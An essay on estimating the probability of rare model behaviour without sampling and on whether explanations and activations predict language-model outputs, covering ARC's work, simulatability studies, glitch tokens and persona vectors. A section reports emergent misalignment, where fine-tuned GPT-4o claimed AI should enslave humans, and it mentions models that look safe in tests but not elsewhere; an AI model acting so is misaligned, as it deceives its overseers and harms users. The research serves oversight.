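The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding a model's structure could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare behaviour. In its example, a program classifies a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and someone who understands the model's structure knows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing a catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about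 3 million.

The reduction in samples depends entirely on the three conditions being independent, and 3 million samples can't confirm that they are. If the conditions shared a cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate, and the samples would probably contain only a few cases that showed this. Independence therefore has to be established by analysing the model.

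A small logical circuit shows how such an analysis can account for dependence. The circuit has two parts, "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃", and outputs 1 when both are true. Each input is independently true half the time, so each part is true with probability ¼. Treating the parts as independent gives 1/16, but the correct probability is ⅛ because both parts use x₂. The covariance of the two parts, which measures how far they tend to be true together, is also 1/16, and adding it to the first estimate gives ⅛.

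In a neural network, the calculation carries averages and covariances forward from one layer to the next. Take a unit with weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average after ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), which here is about 1.995. Estimating this average to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 pairs of inputs.

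The calculation was exact for this unit, but errors can appear in later layers because activations no longer follow a bell curve after ReLU. In a wide network, the next layer's sums are often close to a bell curve again. The calculation can correct for the remaining difference by also tracking cumulants of third and higher order. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The higher orders are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from it.

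### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle states that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for every type of network there is an estimation method, and for every set of weights a short explanation of their structure, such that the method can use the explanation to estimate the network's average output within these limits:

- running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one forward pass
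- average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The number ε sets the precision. Running 1/ε² random inputs through the network takes about as long as the method and gives the same average squared error, so with ε = 0.01 the method has to match the accuracy of 10,000 samples in about the same time. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it, because only the estimation method has to use it.

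The first version of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could contain the right answer. In the corrected version, the network receives a second input, called the context, and the method has to estimate the average output for randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't list all those answers in advance.

The principle is a conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center illustrates its key word, "mechanistic", with an example rather than a formal definition, which it does not have. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 that were tested, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output other than zero. A sampling method estimates the average as 1, while a mechanistic method estimates it as 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 known cases and draws no conclusion from them about the others. If the network does always output 1, the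 mechanistic method needs an explanation of why before it can estimate the average as 1.

This caution is meant for models that may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, but researchers can still check whether a particular method beats sampling. ARC also expects that a method which matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, whose structure it can exploit.

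If the principle is true, a suitable explanation exists, but it may still be impossible to find in a finished network. Finding it could be hopeless if someone had deliberately disguised the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to build up the explanation during training, as the network's structure forms. Under this plan, a company with only the finished weights might be unable to make the estimate.

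### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The AlgZoo networks, which ARC released in January 2026, show how far such deductions have got with trained networks. Three of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Deduced estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
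| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

For the ten-parameter network, ARC deduced the error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights. The network has no biases, so the difference between its two logits follows a simple formula in each of six wedges that meet at (0, 0):

second logit − first logit = a₀ × x₀ − a₁ × x₁

The positive numbers a₀ and a₁ vary from wedge to wedge. The network should pick position 1 when x₀ is larger and position 0 when x₁ is larger. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network always picks the correct position.

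The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line about 0.014 degrees away from the correct one. It errs only in the two slivers between these lines, one on each side of (0, 0). When both inputs come from the same bell curve, every direction from (0, 0) is equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

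2 × 0.014 / 360 ≈ 1/13,000

This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs for similar precision.

ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, everything the analyst had to check that could have turned out otherwise. Here the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in four wedges for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for about 22, which makes about 40 in total. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and thinks this one plausibly passes.

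Going through the regions one by one was already inadequate for the 32-parameter network, which has four hidden units. ARC found approximate symmetries that let it treat several regions together. The resulting estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. ARC also used the analysis to write a better set of weights by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

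The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units. Two of them, numbered 2 and 4, work together to keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of both units' old values. Unit 4 subtracts that sum from the new number and applies ReLU. On a list that begins 3, 7, 5, their values are approximately:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
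| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Unit 2 therefore holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if there was no positive number), and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that value. Three more units build on these two by comparing the latest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave out one particular recent number from the comparison. This helps because leaving out a number lowers the maximum of a list to the second-largest number only if the number left out was the largest. ARC extended the idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units that is 99% accurate.

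ARC's analysis of the trained network stopped there. The other 11 hidden units are mostly more densely connected, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to those in its handmade version. It also had not worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up. It therefore had no way to deduce an estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling, and it published the problem as a challenge.

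Anyone can quickly explain any single output of this network by tracing its arithmetic, since a full run involves 160 weighted sums, 160 hidden activations and 10 logits, or 330 numbers in all. The network's accuracy is also easy to measure by sampling, since 10,000 random lists give it to within about 0.2 percentage points. But nobody at ARC could deduce the accuracy from the weights with as little computation as it takes to measure it.

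### Wide networks with random weights

Deduction has worked better on much larger, untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method estimates a particular network's average from its weights, without running any inputs through it. The older theory of wide networks instead describes what random weights do on average.

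The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, it needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, but they used ReLU in most of their experiments.

With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they became less efficient than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. According to the proof, a wider network would restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage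 in running time is smaller because the current program spends most of its time on a small share of those operations.

The method was especially good at rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a probability. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, their estimates had a typical error below 30% and took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, which would usually contain no such event.

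### How much these networks say about language models

A sceptic may object that we can't learn much about a chatbot from random or tiny networks. For random networks, the objection seems right, because the method relies on independent weights and training removes that independence. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suspect that the guarantees stop holding once the weights are no longer random.

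ARC was also working on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training adjusts only the output weights, and reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025. *A Mike's-Eye View* later stated that the group did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which a method has to use a network's structure, and that continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

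The objection is weaker against AlgZoo, because training produced those networks. ARC argues that language models can easily do the same tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully must first be able to understand these networks. A company that only wants to know its leak rate may not need full understanding, including how the model compares numbers. The relevant part of a large model could turn out to have a simple structure, like the three independent conditions, though nobody has yet shown this for a real chatbot. The 432-parameter network is good evidence that no general method for making such an estimate was available when ARC set its challenge, but it doesn't prove that the estimate is impossible.

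Language models also receive inputs that no formula describes. Even a perfect mechanistic method could not deduce from the weights how many people will ask for help with homework, so somebody has to count them. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts sampling for this purpose, on the grounds that training may have shaped a model to look safe, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to fool its observers. This is reasonable for ordinary customers, but people who want the password will write their messages to get it and change them when they fail, so last month's messages are a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

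## Whether explanations of known outputs predict new ones

Sampling and mechanistic estimates don't require a person to understand why a network behaves as it does, but an engineer who has explained one password leak may hope to use her explanation to predict which other messages will cause a leak. A network is simulatable to the extent that a person or program can predict its output on a new input without running it. An explanation helps if it makes these predictions more accurate. The subtraction that explained the ten-weight network's output on (3, 5) would not have helped predict the altered version's wrong output on (5, 3).

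### Early tests of simulatability

Suppose a network gives the output y on the input x, and somebody offers an explanation e. A predictor P first guesses the output on a new input x′ without the explanation, then guesses again with it:

- first guess = P(x, y, x′)
- second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design to compare two kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. People can often predict an output without an explanation, for example by assuming that the network will be correct, so only improvement over the first guess counts in the explanation's favour.

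Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate this improvement. They collected 2,166 predictions from students about two kinds of network. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 examples and then predicted the outputs on new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and its output and predicted the output after a small change to the input. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't predict its outputs just by giving the correct answer.

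The experiment compared five explanation methods. One, LIME, runs a network on many variations of an input and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, so that the weights show how much each word or fact mattered. It raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Another method, which shows a known example that the network treats as similar, raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance, so two significant results are modest evidence.

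One failure involved the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network classified as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the classification to negative. LIME had started from a baseline of 0.91 in favour of positive and given five words weights below 0.04. Those five included the three replaced words, but their weights were too small to suggest that replacing them would reverse the classification. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions made with an explanation were correct.

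Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, though they could not rule out a small connection.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model's explanation of its own answer fails to predict another answer. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

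For each explanation, Chen and colleagues generated related questions and kept those for which the explanation implied an answer. Precision was the share of these on which the model gave the implied answer. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because the researchers didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without them. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), so training a model to give explanations that people like would not necessarily produce explanations that help them predict its behaviour.

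### Newer tests of models' own explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included the missing comparison. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain it. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a real case that differed in one or two facts. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

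(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it gains 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, for a score of 30%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the errors.

However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

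Much of the benefit may not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For the leading GPT-5 models, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. The difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons, but a model with no access to the original's activations could still write explanations that provided roughly nine-tenths of the improvement.

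*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that models' explanations improved predictions by both people and other models. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. Better guesses probably don't account for all of these gains. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than chance. It could decline to guess, so explanations may have helped partly by leading it to answer more often.

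A prediction about a chatbot's reply has to allow for many possible wordings. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the predictor describe a set of possible outputs and counts the prediction as correct if the actual output falls within it. The set must be much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, or the prediction would be right whatever the model wrote.

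### Predictions from activations

A model's own explanation may leave out what happened inside it, so its activations might give better predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour from real conversations. For example, one line of code produced random numbers from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. After an AI investigator renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 runs.

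The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read activations. The first tool lists the active features, the second describes an activation in words, and the third is a model that answers questions about activations.

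None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another model had worked overnight to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the detail that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. For the tool that describes activations in words, a separate model found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims.

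Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change a prompt or an activation, because these could come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. They also didn't test methods that trace connections between features, such as attribution graphs. Their result therefore counts against three ways of reading activations, but it doesn't show that the weights and activations lack the information needed for prediction.

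Training on past experiments worked better. After learning from many claims with known results, two Qwen models could predict how edits would change their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 could from the conversation alone. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so neither had a measurable advantage in predicting itself, unlike the models tested by Mayne and colleagues.

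### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Internal patterns have produced better forecasts in small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
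- The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nested rule, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `))`. Every model learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy, but the models differed when the researchers tested them on strings like `())(`, which has two parentheses of each kind but breaks the nested rule at its third symbol. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Another 18 accepted a new string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings.

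Li and colleagues used a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow on new strings, examining the heads only on familiar strings. They recorded how strongly each head attended to each parenthesis just before the model answered. In some heads, a single threshold separated the attention on positions that broke the nested rule from the attention on all other positions. If this separation held in a head for at least 80% of the relevant strings, they took this as a sign that the model would follow the nested rule on new strings.

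None of the one-layer models had such a head, and none learned the nested rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no detectable head of this kind, so the test missed them.

The researchers also tested whether predicting a model's behaviour required looking inside it. They scored each forecasting method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen model that follows the nested rule above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Forecasts based only on training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95, while those based on the attention heads scored 0.85. For models trained with a combination of settings that was new to the method, the scores fell to 0.54 and 0.73. Internal evidence was therefore most useful when the method lacked data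 on similar models.

### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

A head that predicts a rule doesn't necessarily help the model follow it. Li and colleagues distinguish two main types of head. Violation-detecting heads attend more to positions that break the nested rule. Sign-matching heads attend more to those positions only if the last symbol also breaks the rule, and otherwise attend to the positions that comply.

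To test what these patterns did, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On new strings, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nested rule less often after this change, which suggests that those heads had helped. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often after the change, so those heads had interfered with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

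The researchers found the opposite effects by sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but a forecaster would have only the familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, equalizing attention tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. A pattern can still predict a rule while suppressing it, but that doesn't fully explain why the forecasts worked.

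A second experiment used 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. The training examples didn't reveal whether to move the first auxiliary verb to the front or the main one. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". In 59 models, an attention head reliably attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76% of these models mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, and the published figures imply that about 40% of the other models did too. Removing the attention pattern barely changed the outputs. Li and colleagues therefore treat the suppression they found with parentheses as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

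### Odd tokens

Explaining a surprising output can help researchers predict how a model will respond to other inputs. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens that made OpenAI's GPT-3 models behave strangely. When they asked one model to repeat the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". Other tokens led to evasive or insulting replies.

The name belonged to a Reddit user who posted very often in a forum devoted to counting. The usual explanation is that OpenAI built the models' vocabulary from text in which the name was common but trained them on text in which it hardly appeared, so the name got its own token but training had little opportunity to adjust the weights for it.

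This explanation implies that such tokens should leave signs in the weights. When a model predicts the next token, a training step changes the output weights of each token i by:

−(step size) × (pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i, h is the vector of final activations, and yᵢ is 1 if token i came next and 0 if it didn't. For a token that never appears, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its output weights away from h. This happens to all unused tokens, so they end up with similar output weights. Their input embeddings don't get these updates, and they shrink towards zero if the training method steadily reduces all weights.

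In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo used these signs to search the weights of many companies' models. They selected the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary, then checked whether the model could repeat those tokens. Typically 5% to 50% of the selected tokens failed, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Many candidates were false alarms, but examining the weights greatly narrowed the search before anyone ran the models. The method could predict which tokens would cause trouble, but not specific answers such as "distribute".

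### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Unexpectedly, the resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including assertions that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

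Few people seem to have expected the results. Before publishing, the group mixed them into a long list of possible results and asked other researchers to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence than ratings collected after publication, which hindsight bias could have affected.

In June 2025 OpenAI researchers traced the effect to "persona features". They compared activations from before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many mostly inactive features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. In some experiments the feature also gave early warning,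 becoming more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the standard test still found no misaligned answers.

Later that year, researchers working with Anthropic used a similar idea to forecast the effect of training data before using it. They defined a persona vector v for a trait, such as evil or flattery, as the model's average activations during replies that show the trait minus its average activations during replies that don't. They scored a set of training data as:

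average over all examples of (activations on the training reply − activations on the model's own reply) · v

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. A high score means the training replies lie further in the direction of the trait than the replies the model would have written itself, so training on them should strengthen the trait.

The scores predicted which data sets would strengthen the traits in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also identified examples from real conversations that strengthened a trait, even after another model had filtered out the obvious cases. Separately, the strength of the trait correlated with how far fine-tuning had shifted the activations along the vector, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. This shift was measured after fine-tuning, so the correlation shows how well the vector tracks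 a trait, not how well the trait can be predicted from the data.

### Whether one must already know what to look for

In each of these successes, researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for. Li and colleagues had designed the two rules themselves. Land and Bartolo searched for tokens like the ones that had already caused trouble, and researchers must choose a trait before they can construct a persona vector. Researchers could not have used any of this work to predict emergent misalignment before Betley's group found it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful patterns are harder to find when one doesn't know in advance how models might behave on new data.

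The tests on natural conversations support this objection. Tools that read activations had done well in earlier contests, in which researchers secretly trained a model to have an odd habit and others had to discover it. In one contest, the model had a secret word, and one strategy that worked was to look for active concepts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues argue that such narrow training leaves obvious traces. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a strange reply is usually some detail of the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", and nothing in the activations marks that detail as unusual.

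Defenders reply that these tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested an explanation. In one, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but not the replies. They report that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tools were necessary. But Opus was explaining behaviour that had already occurred, so its success doesn't mean it could have predicted that behaviour.

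A stronger reply is to use an explanation to predict a failure that nobody has seen yet. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that came close to this. Gurnee's group inspected the attention patterns of a model that tracked the length of a line of text, then built a kind of visual illusion that should make the model fail. They used the result to confirm their account of how the model worked. They chose the task themselves, but they derived the particular failure from their explanation.

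Some researchers now want to make such predictions a standard test. Li and colleagues propose judging an interpretation by whether it predicts outputs on unseen inputs, as well as by the effects of changing activations. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their translation example, researchers who had never thought of gender bias might notice that a model represents professions and genders in overlapping ways. They could then predict that it will mistranslate sentences about women doctors, and write some to check.

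Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by these standards, and none met all three. They rated attention patterns as failing every standard, but Li and colleagues used attention patterns to make their forecasts. The difference may be that a picture of attention is not a prediction by itself, while Li and colleagues stated exactly which pattern would go with which rule and checked this on models they had set aside.
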